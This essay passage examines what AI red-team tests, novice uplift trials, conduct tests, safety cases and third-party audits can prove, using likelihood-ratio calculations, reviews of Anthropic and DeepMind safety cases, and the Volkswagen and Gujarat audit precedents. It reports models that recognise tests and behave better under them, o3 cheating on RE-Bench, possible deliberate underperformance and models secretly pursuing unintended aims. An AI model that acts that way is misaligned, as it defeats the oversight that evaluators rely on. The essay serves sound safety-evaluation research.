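Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a failure should change a reader's mind. The paper is a preprint from the research unit of APIsec, a security company, but anyone can check its central calculation by hand. A tester sends a model 520 prompts, the number in a widely used benchmark, and gets no harmful answers. Assume that an unsafe system gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such prompts and a safe one to 0.05%. The probabilities of a clean result are:

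safe: 0.9995^520 ≈ 0.77

unsafe: 0.999^520 ≈ 0.59

A perfect result on an honest test has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.3, in favor of the safer hypothesis, which raises a reader's confidence in that hypothesis from 50% to about 56%. Even if the safe system never gave a harmful answer, the ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7, because most unsafe systems would pass too.

The same 520 prompts are much more useful for common harms. If an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, a clean result is almost 14 times as likely from the safe system. Kaur calculates that reaching a ratio of 10 takes 458 prompts at those rates, 4,602 when harm is a tenth as common, and 46,049 when it is a hundredth as common. A clean run of 520 also gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 0.57%. A service that received a million requests of that kind could still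 give more than 5,000 harmful answers.

Writing enough prompts that test different things is a bigger obstacle to larger tests than computing time. At an assumed 10 cents per answer, running 46,049 prompts would cost about $4,600. Benchmarks often consist of variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between the answers, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150. The ratio in the rare-harm example then falls to roughly 1.1.

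A skilled attack can be far more informative than a long list of prompts. In an example from Kaur, which uses illustrative rates rather than measured ones, a team's procedure finds harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, which raises a reader's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 90%. But if the procedure finds harm in 85% of safe systems, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses, the ratio is only 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a clean result strong evidence of safety.

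Calculating the ratio requires knowing how often the team succeeds against a system known to be unsafe. Kaur recommends measuring this on a reference model that has the dangerous ability, and reports that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the team's success rate. The number of trials can also be misleading, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has made one attempt rather than a hundred independent ones.

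Red-teaming costs are harder to find than benchmark prices, so the costs here are invented. Suppose a skilled campaign costs $200,000 and finds no harm in 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. If developers repeat independent campaigns until one finds no harm, a clean result costs a safe developer about $222,000 on average and an unsafe one $2 million. The unsafe developer pays more, as a credible signal requires. But it can instead hire a weak team for $20,000 that finds harm in only 10% of unsafe systems, which cuts its average cost to about $22,000. Both developers can then announce that outside experts attacked their model and found no harm.

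The unsafe developer can also train its model to refuse the prompts in a public benchmark. The model may then pass every time but still answer the same requests when they are reworded. Outsiders can detect this by rewording the prompts, if they can test the system with the safeguards ordinary users encounter. A developer's private testing campaign is harder for them to judge. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports also left out the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

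### Trials with novices

Researchers can directly test whether a model would help people who have never worked in a laboratory by giving some of them the model, giving others only the internet, and comparing what the two groups achieve. A high score on a biology exam does not show whether the model would help them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices to the two groups and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The novices worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Those in the model group could use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

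In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62 (a large increase).

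The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. Its interval was wide because few people finished. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, but the internet group's rate was only 6.6%. From that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for the main finding of no significant difference. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the trial would find no significant difference about 95% of the time if models had no effect, and 64% of the time if they raised the success rate to 12%, a ratio of about 1.5. If they raised it to 17%, the ratio would be about 3.5. The $1.9 million study therefore did little to rule out a doubling of the success rate, although it was carefully designed and its staff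 had no apparent wish to hide such an effect.

Experts still learned a good deal from it. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without a model and 27% with one, so even the rate without a model surprised them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. METR adds that several people lowered their estimates somewhat.

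A developer that wanted a finding of no difference could get one for less money by running a smaller trial. With ten people in each group, a trial would detect the rise from 6.6% to 17% only about 4% of the time, and a null result would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. The developer could also set tasks so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds, which need not cost extra. Active Site's tasks were harder than expected, which reduced its trial's power in the same way. Or the developer could give participants too little practice with the model. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. However, heavier users of the model did no better at growing cells, the one task where enough people succeeded to compare them.

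An outsider can detect most of these weaknesses if the researchers publish enough detail. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues report the sample size, the uncertainty intervals and the chance of detecting an effect. They also disclose that they lowered one success threshold after the work ended but before they knew which participants were in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, was one of the trial's funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

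A desk-based study is easier to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited groups of 10 and 47 people for written and programming tasks. Such a study can show whether a model improves a novice's answers, but not whether the novice can then do the work by hand.

Delaying a release costs a developer more than the trial itself. If a month's delay costs $83 million in sales, as in the earlier illustration, waiting eight weeks for a trial would cost about $150 million, roughly 80 times the cost of the trial. A safe developer and an unsafe one would both lose that money, so the delay does not help distinguish them. Either could avoid the delay by citing a trial of an older model. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check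 whether cheaper tests can be trusted, and notes that adding another model costs little once the participants are in place.

### Tests of the model's own conduct

Some tests give a model the chance to deceive its users, disable monitoring or sabotage its task, without asking it to cause harm. The favourable result is that the model does none of these things. These tests probably take about as much computing time as other tests in which a model works through a task over many steps. Staff also have to invent believable situations and read what the model did.

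Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and from ordinary use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one record of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. However, a model may not make this distinction unprompted, and it may behave no differently if it does.

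A clean test record can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can recognise tests. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real, and a safe one never misbehaves. If the unsafe model recognises none of 50 independent tests, it has a 0.5% chance of a clean record. The safe model is then about 190 times as likely to produce one, which is a likelihood ratio of about 190. If the unsafe model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its chance of a clean record rises to 36%, and the ratio falls to less than 3. If it recognises and behaves perfectly in all of them, the ratio is 1, however many tests the developer pays for.

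An unsafe system that recognizes a test can get a clean result more easily without any effort by its developer, who may sincerely believe the result. A developer can also make a clean result easier to get, deliberately or carelessly, by training the model on situations like those in the test or by setting it up so badly that it never gets far enough into a task to misbehave. Hugging Face describes an airline customer-service benchmark in which a program that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. A conduct test that counts every absence of harm as a pass would give such a program a perfect score.

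Models also sometimes cheat by getting a high score without doing the task. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, or about 30%, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a larger set of tasks. In a capability test, undetected cheating makes a model look more able than it is, which makes it harder to show that the model lacks an ability. If testers score the cheating as failure, they may miss an ability that the model would have shown without cheating. In a test that rewards safe behaviour, undetected cheating makes an unsafe model look safe.

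Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent for a product that passed a test without having the tested property. The company sold about 11 million cars worldwide with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On ordinary roads, some American models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but cars with the software passed as reliably as clean ones, so regulators could not use a pass to tell them apart. A stricter laboratory limit would not have helped much while the software could respond to it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on public roads with portable instruments.

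Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. Road testing is also harder to replicate for AI. Records of real use can show how a model behaves in ordinary work, but a developer cannot give it a real chance to cause a disaster just to see whether it would.

Specialists disagree about whether current conduct tests understate or exaggerate the danger. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, considers the tests less reliable than developers' reports suggest. It thinks models probably recognise tests and may not be showing all they can do. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that staged temptations can reveal bad tendencies but can never provide strong evidence of good ones. Other critics think the tests exaggerate the danger. Transformer's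 *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who complains that most papers on models that scheme against their users rely on cherry-picked results. Both criticisms can be right, because an artificial situation might provoke misconduct that would never happen in practice, and a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would in real use.

A clean conduct result is therefore harder for an outsider to judge than any of the others. The full records help because they show whether the situations were believable and whether the model remarked that it was in a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that it didn't.

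### The four kinds compared

The table assumes that the developer runs or commissions the evaluation itself and that readers see only what it publishes.

| Evaluation | Known or likely outlay | What a careful developer of a safe system pays for | Cheapest favourable result for an unsafe system | Can an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | About $10 per long hacking attempt; thousands of dollars for some full benchmarks; up to millions to write one | Large budgets, good tools and many attempts | Stop early or use a poor set-up; this can cost a small fraction of a thorough test | Partly, from the settings, the records and scores at several budgets |
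| Attacks on misuse safeguards | Bills rarely public; sending prompts is cheap, skilled attackers are not | Independent campaigns by a team that has proved it can find harm | Hire weak attackers, or train the model to refuse known prompts | Only with exact counts, the team's success rate on an unsafe model, or a chance to attack the system |
| Trials with novices | $1.9 million and over a year's work by four people for the largest public trial | Enough participants, training and time to detect an effect | Run a small trial, set tasks that are too hard, or cite a trial of an older model | Mostly, if the researchers register the plan and publish the numbers |
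| Tests of the model's own conduct | Probably similar to other multi-step tests, plus staff time | Believable situations and close reading of the records | Use tests that the model recognises or has trained on; this may need no extra spending | Rarely, because a clean record looks the same if the model recognised the test |

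## Whether a safety case is harder to write for an unsafe system

A safety case combines evaluation results like these into an argument that the system is acceptably safe. If the system is unsafe, some part of that argument must be wrong. Whether the error makes the safety case harder to write depends largely on who reviews it and what they can ask for.

### Building a case from claims, arguments and evidence

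Many safety cases follow a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement. Evidence is material, such as test data, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule for inferring a claim from evidence, or a broad claim from several narrow ones.

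*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the format to an inability claim about cyberattacks. It relies mainly on two kinds of argument. Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as the risk from familiar kinds of attack and the risk from new ones. Substitution replaces a claim that testers cannot test directly with a similar one that they can. For example, they may treat a model's failure at a set of hacking exercises as a sign that it is bad at hacking. Decomposition needs the further claim that the parts cover everything, and substitution needs the claim that the exercises resemble real attacks. The format also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

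This example follows the same pattern, with invented scores. A developer worries that its model might let people with no security training find flaws in power grid software as well as a junior security specialist could. It chooses 40 exercises in finding flaws in computer systems. Untrained people solve 4 of them with only an internet search, untrained people who use the model solve 9, and junior specialists solve 16. Because 9 is well below 16, the developer concludes that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

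| What the developer claims | What could be false or hidden if the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| We have identified the easiest ways for the model to help an attacker. | An easier way exists, perhaps one that only intelligence agencies know about, or the developer left it out. |
| We will notice new kinds of attack and respond in time. | The harm spreads too quickly, or the developer is unwilling to withdraw a profitable model. |
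| The 40 exercises are a good substitute for real flaws. | The model is better at finding real flaws, or the developer chose exercises that it does badly on. |
| A score of 16 marks the danger level. | Most junior specialists would score only 8, and the developer recruited unusually good ones. |
| Untrained people with the model scored 9. | The developer misreported the score or left out higher ones. |
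| The testers brought out everything relevant that the model can do. | They used poor tools or stopped early, or the model deliberately underperformed. |

If the six claims together imply that a model is safe, at least one of them is false for an unsafe model, so its developer cannot make all six truthfully, while the developer of a safe model may be able to. This would make the safety case harder to write for an unsafe model if a reviewer checked every claim. But Goemans and colleagues leave some of the supporting claims as assumptions without evidence, including the claim that they have identified all the main reasons why a test might understate a model's ability. If the false claim is one of these, the developer can assert it without extra work. One defeater they list is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model performs poorly.

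The template treats each claim as either true or false, though its designers suggest that future versions could use probabilities. If a reader were 95% confident in each of the six claims, and the claims were independent, she would be only about 74% confident that all six were true (0.95^6). A model can be safe even if one of the claims is false, so her confidence in its safety could be higher, but she would need reasons from outside this argument.

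### Writing, testing and answering objections

The production cost of a safety case has three main parts: writing the document, generating new evidence, and answering objections.

Writing a safety case takes about as much work for an unsafe system as for a safe one. Either way, people have to describe the model, set out the claims and draw the diagrams. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe can write the same sentences as quickly as one that is right. A developer that knows its system is unsafe also has to avoid contradicting its own records, which is easy if nobody else can read them. If a reviewer can read them and question staff, the developer has to keep everyone's account consistent, much as Sanchirico's careless driver has to coach his witnesses until their stories agree.

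Safety evidence may even be easier to produce for an unsafe system than for a safe one, because the developer can stop its own tests early. The developer should expect it to be harder only if someone else sets the test.

Objections may also be harder to answer for an unsafe system if the reviewer can require new tests. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the developer chose easy exercises and asks how the model performs on 40 new ones. Any developer can answer a published question with a paragraph explaining why the original exercises were adequate, but the developer of an unsafe system may not have a satisfactory answer if the reviewer can insist on the new test.

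Suppose the writing and initial tests cost $1 million, and the reviewer raises three objections. A written reply costs $10,000 and a new experiment costs $200,000. Each experiment gives a satisfactory result for 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones, and the experiments' results are independent of each other.

| What the reviewer can require | Cost of one attempt | Safe systems that satisfy the reviewer | Unsafe systems that satisfy the reviewer | Likelihood ratio |
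|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written reply | $1.03 million | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A new experiment for each objection | $1.6 million | 86% | 22% | About 4 |

The experiments raise a reader's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to about 80%, whereas the written replies leave it at 50%. If developers could start again after each failure, an accepted case would cost about $1.9 million on average for a safe system and $7.4 million for an unsafe one. Neither amount would deter a developer with $83 million at stake, so here too the reader learns only from the results.

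A developer may also respond to a failed experiment by fixing its system. The repair then counts toward c_U, and the case that eventually satisfies the reviewer describes a safer system than the original. As with Sanchirico's higher fine, the requirement can improve conduct even if every developer presents the same evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases were common in industries such as nuclear power, offshore oil and aviation long before AI developers took an interest in them. One of their best-known failures involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. This danger had been in the design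 for decades.

The Ministry of Defence and its contractors prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 but missed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems, the main contractor, left roughly 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

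The aircraft's being unsafe did not make its safety case harder to write. The case probably took less work than a good one, which would have required a proper investigation of every hazard. Its writers did not have to invent a story about the hot pipe, because they had not recognised the danger.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence for that conclusion and discount evidence against it (confirmation bias). She argues that safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer with that goal would have had a reason to look for every place in the Nimrod where fuel could reach a hot surface.

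Leveson's criticism is a serious problem for any attempt to make safety cases credible by deterring lies. Authors who believe their system is safe don't expect to be caught lying, and they may never commission the test that would prove them wrong.

### Explicit objections, outside reviewers and living documents

Defenders of safety cases agree that confirmation bias is a danger, but think the process can counter it. One method is to make authors list the objections, or "defeaters", to their own case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example with a table of defeaters, grouped by the part of the argument they challenge. One is that an AI might use strategies with no human equivalent, so comparing it with human ability could understate the risk. Another is that two claims depend on the same kind of substitute test. Some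 defeaters remain open, and the paper says this should not be treated as evidence that the case will fail. AISI adds that writing out the argument makes it easier to find specific points of disagreement.

A table of defeaters gives readers somewhere to start, but the developer decides which objections to include. If readers compare safety cases by counting open defeaters, the developer has a reason to leave out the difficult ones.

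Outside reviewers have less reason to go easy on the system. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that a system was not safe to deploy. They examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which concerned the danger that a model might secretly pursue aims its developer never intended. DeepMind argued that such a model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

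Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also found that DeepMind had not explained in detail who would use the model and for what, and they could not tell whether the case had influenced any real deployment decision. They judged the tests to be moderately strong evidence that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

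The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at Knight Capital, a trading firm, caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Neither incident required stealth, but both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail but not how often a deliberate saboteur would get past them.

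DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. Barrett and colleagues say closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information. Instead they worked out for themselves how the model might cause harm and how rigorous the case needed to be. A developer whose reviewers do this work avoids doing it itself, whether or not its system is safe. The flaws in the case also don't show that Gemini was unsafe. The reviewers attribute them to the immaturity of the whole field, so a perfectly safe model's case might well have contained the same ones.

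Defenders also want safety cases to be kept up to date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that older industries maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Lee and colleagues propose that developers keep adding test results and operating data, while a government body or accredited third party checks that the case is still sound. An AI developer has a particular reason to do this, because improving its product may undermine its own inability claim. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of the abilities DeepMind tested for, including situational awareness, also make a product more useful. They recommend stating in advance what behaviour would invalidate the case.

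Regular updates to a safety case could make an unsafe system harder to defend over time, because such a system will probably cause more incidents than a safe one and its developer will have to explain each of them. The updates will not have this effect if the developer can keep incidents private or rewrite the case to accommodate every new failure.

### When AI helps with the writing

AI models can draft arguments and replies to objections, so writing them takes everyone less effort. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) studies how such help affects job applications. Vaccari builds on Spence's model, replacing education with a written application, and assumes the employer cannot see whether AI helped write it. In this model, AI saves weak applicants more effort than strong ones, which narrows the difference in effort between them.

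In this example, which uses Vaccari's assumptions but invented figures, applicants gain $1,000 if the employer thinks they are strong instead of weak. Each unit of quality in an application costs a weak applicant $10 in effort and a strong one $5. A strong applicant can stand out by producing 100 units for $500, because copying them would cost a weak applicant $1,000, the entire gain.

Now suppose that AI lowers the cost of each unit to $4 for a weak applicant and $3 for a strong one, including the price of the AI and the effort of editing. A weak applicant could copy 100 units for only $400, so the strong applicant has to produce 250, at a cost of $750. The strong applicant pays $250 more than before, and the employer learns nothing more.

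AI can also lead to pooling. Suppose half the applicants are strong and the AI provider charges a $240 membership fee on top of the costs above. Membership saves a weak applicant $6 per unit and a strong applicant only $2, so it pays for itself at 40 units for the weak and 120 for the strong. Both kinds of applicant may then submit applications with 40 units of quality. The weak ones use AI at a total cost of $400, while the strong ones write their own for $200. The employer cannot tell them apart, so it pays each the average value, $500.

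A strong applicant could not convince the employer by going from 40 units to 100, because this would cost a strong applicant $300 but a weak one, who already has a membership, only $240. To prove their ability, strong applicants would have to produce more than 200 units, which would cost at least $640 extra and gain them only $500. Vaccari also finds outcomes in between, where some weak applicants imitate the strong ones and the rest don't try.

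Employers can avoid some of this by asking for evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. In the model, strong applicants have a larger cost advantage in the trial than in writing, so they rely on the trial first. If a trial were long enough to cost a weak applicant $1,000 in effort and a strong one $300, the employer could tell them apart however easy writing became. But a longer compulsory trial can leave the employer with less information, because an AI provider may respond by changing its product to suit weak applicants.

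Applying these results to safety cases is an inference. The applicants' ability is fixed, whereas a developer can make its system safer. The applicants also buy AI from someone else, whereas a frontier developer can use its own. But polished safety arguments, like written applications, are easier to imitate when writing takes little effort. A long, consistent analysis of hazards used to be some evidence that knowledgeable people had spent months thinking about them. If AI can produce something similar in a day, reviewers may demand much longer documents or stop relying on the prose. A new experiment that the reviewer designs and supervises should lose less of its value.

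### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to published safety cases from a frontier developer. A 2025 pilot report concluded that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other materials, so METR could see what the public version left out. But the reviewers had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they did not expect their methods to work if a developer tried to game the review.

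In 2026 Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, and again gave METR an unredacted report. METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disputed Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested whether the model behaved as Anthropic intended. METR thought the model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misconduct that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

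METR added that it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic could obtain it only by releasing the model. METR published its objections after the release, too late to delay it.

METR reviewed both the report Anthropic first submitted on 11 February and a revised version dated 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the revised version. METR published both reviews and recommended the February review to readers. If it had published only its review of the revised version, a developer that corrected a weak case under pressure would have looked the same as one that got it right the first time.

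Anthropic's broader February 2026 risk report also covered the danger from AI that automates AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A more accurate survey would not answer that objection, which concerns what Anthropic set out to prove. METR again wrote one review of the existing report and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Neither applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, because Anthropic's report made no claims about it.

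### OpenAI's plans for training

OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases earlier, while they are still training a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to the public.

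Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would be responsible for the case, and it would count in their performance reviews. A reviewer with a veto can insist that an objection be answered with an experiment rather than a paragraph. However, these reviewers work for the company, which benefits if training continues. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case were more independent but could not demand anything.

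The guidelines also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do. These records would be harder to tailor to a safety case than a written explanation, as long as reviewers could see all of them.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the plans would be enough, but thought they would be a great improvement on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI says the new requirements slow its releases, but that could happen whether its models are safe or not. Outsiders would learn more from the safety cases themselves, the objections that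 managers raised and the number of training runs they stopped.

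## Independent testers and auditors

An auditor is a person or body outside the developer that has access to non-public information and checks the developer's claims. An auditor might have both the independence of DeepMind's outside reviewers and the inside knowledge of OpenAI's managers.

An audit can make misleading evidence more expensive, because the developer of an unsafe system now has to get its report past someone else. It can deceive the auditor, for example by falsifying records. It can restrict what the auditor sees or publishes. Or it can capture the auditor by giving it a reason to be lenient. The developer will choose the cheapest of these, so:

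c_U with an audit = c_U without one + the audit fee + the cost of the cheapest way past the auditor

In an earlier illustration, a favourable report cost a safe developer $50 million and an unsafe one $70 million. Both bought the report because being believed was worth $83 million to each. Suppose an audit adds $1 million to each developer's costs. Falsifying the records would cost the unsafe developer another $40 million, including the risk of exposure. A contract that denies the auditor access to the records would cost it $2 million instead, and hiring a lenient auditor would cost nothing extra.

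| Rules for the audit | Cheapest way past the auditor | Unsafe developer's total cost | Does it still buy the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor and limits its access | Hire a lenient auditor | $71 million | Yes |
| Developer chooses the auditor but must give full access | Hire a lenient auditor | $71 million | Yes |
| Someone else chooses the auditor, but developer limits access | Restrict access | $73 million | Yes |
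| Someone else chooses the auditor, with full access | Falsify the records | $111 million | No |

The safe developer pays $51 million in every row. With only one reform, the unsafe developer can still easily evade it, so the report is informative only with both reforms.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on reforms of this kind comes from a field experiment on factories. Since 1996 Gujarat, a state in western India, has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and smoke, and reported to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its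 certificate.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking all the readings, so some auditors evidently skipped some.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly picked about half of 473 eligible plants and changed the rules for them for two years:

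- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the pool paid 52,500 rupees to the more accurate half of the auditors, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

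The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges took repeat readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual levels.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter in their smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were actually in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

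If auditors never failed a compliant reading, these figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a report of compliance. Under the old system, about 44% of readings broke the limit and auditors passed about 65% of those, so the ratio was 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5. Under the new rules, auditors passed about 14% of the readings that broke the limit, and the ratio rose to about 7.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement.

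About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for some of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most reason to clean up. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. The audits would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on them.

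Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But they also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or accept a side payment. Without random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee were too low, even a randomly assigned auditor could not afford to do the work.

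### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The leading American proposals rely on licensed private auditors called independent verification organisations. AI developers would mostly choose and pay these auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the proposals for this reason and argues for compulsory insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk also has money at stake.

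In July 2026, Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 2028 a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and its internal controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditor must have no financial conflicts and must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. Such an audit mainly provides evidence about a developer's conduct, so a developer that fully followed its own safety framework could pass even if the framework omitted the most serious danger.

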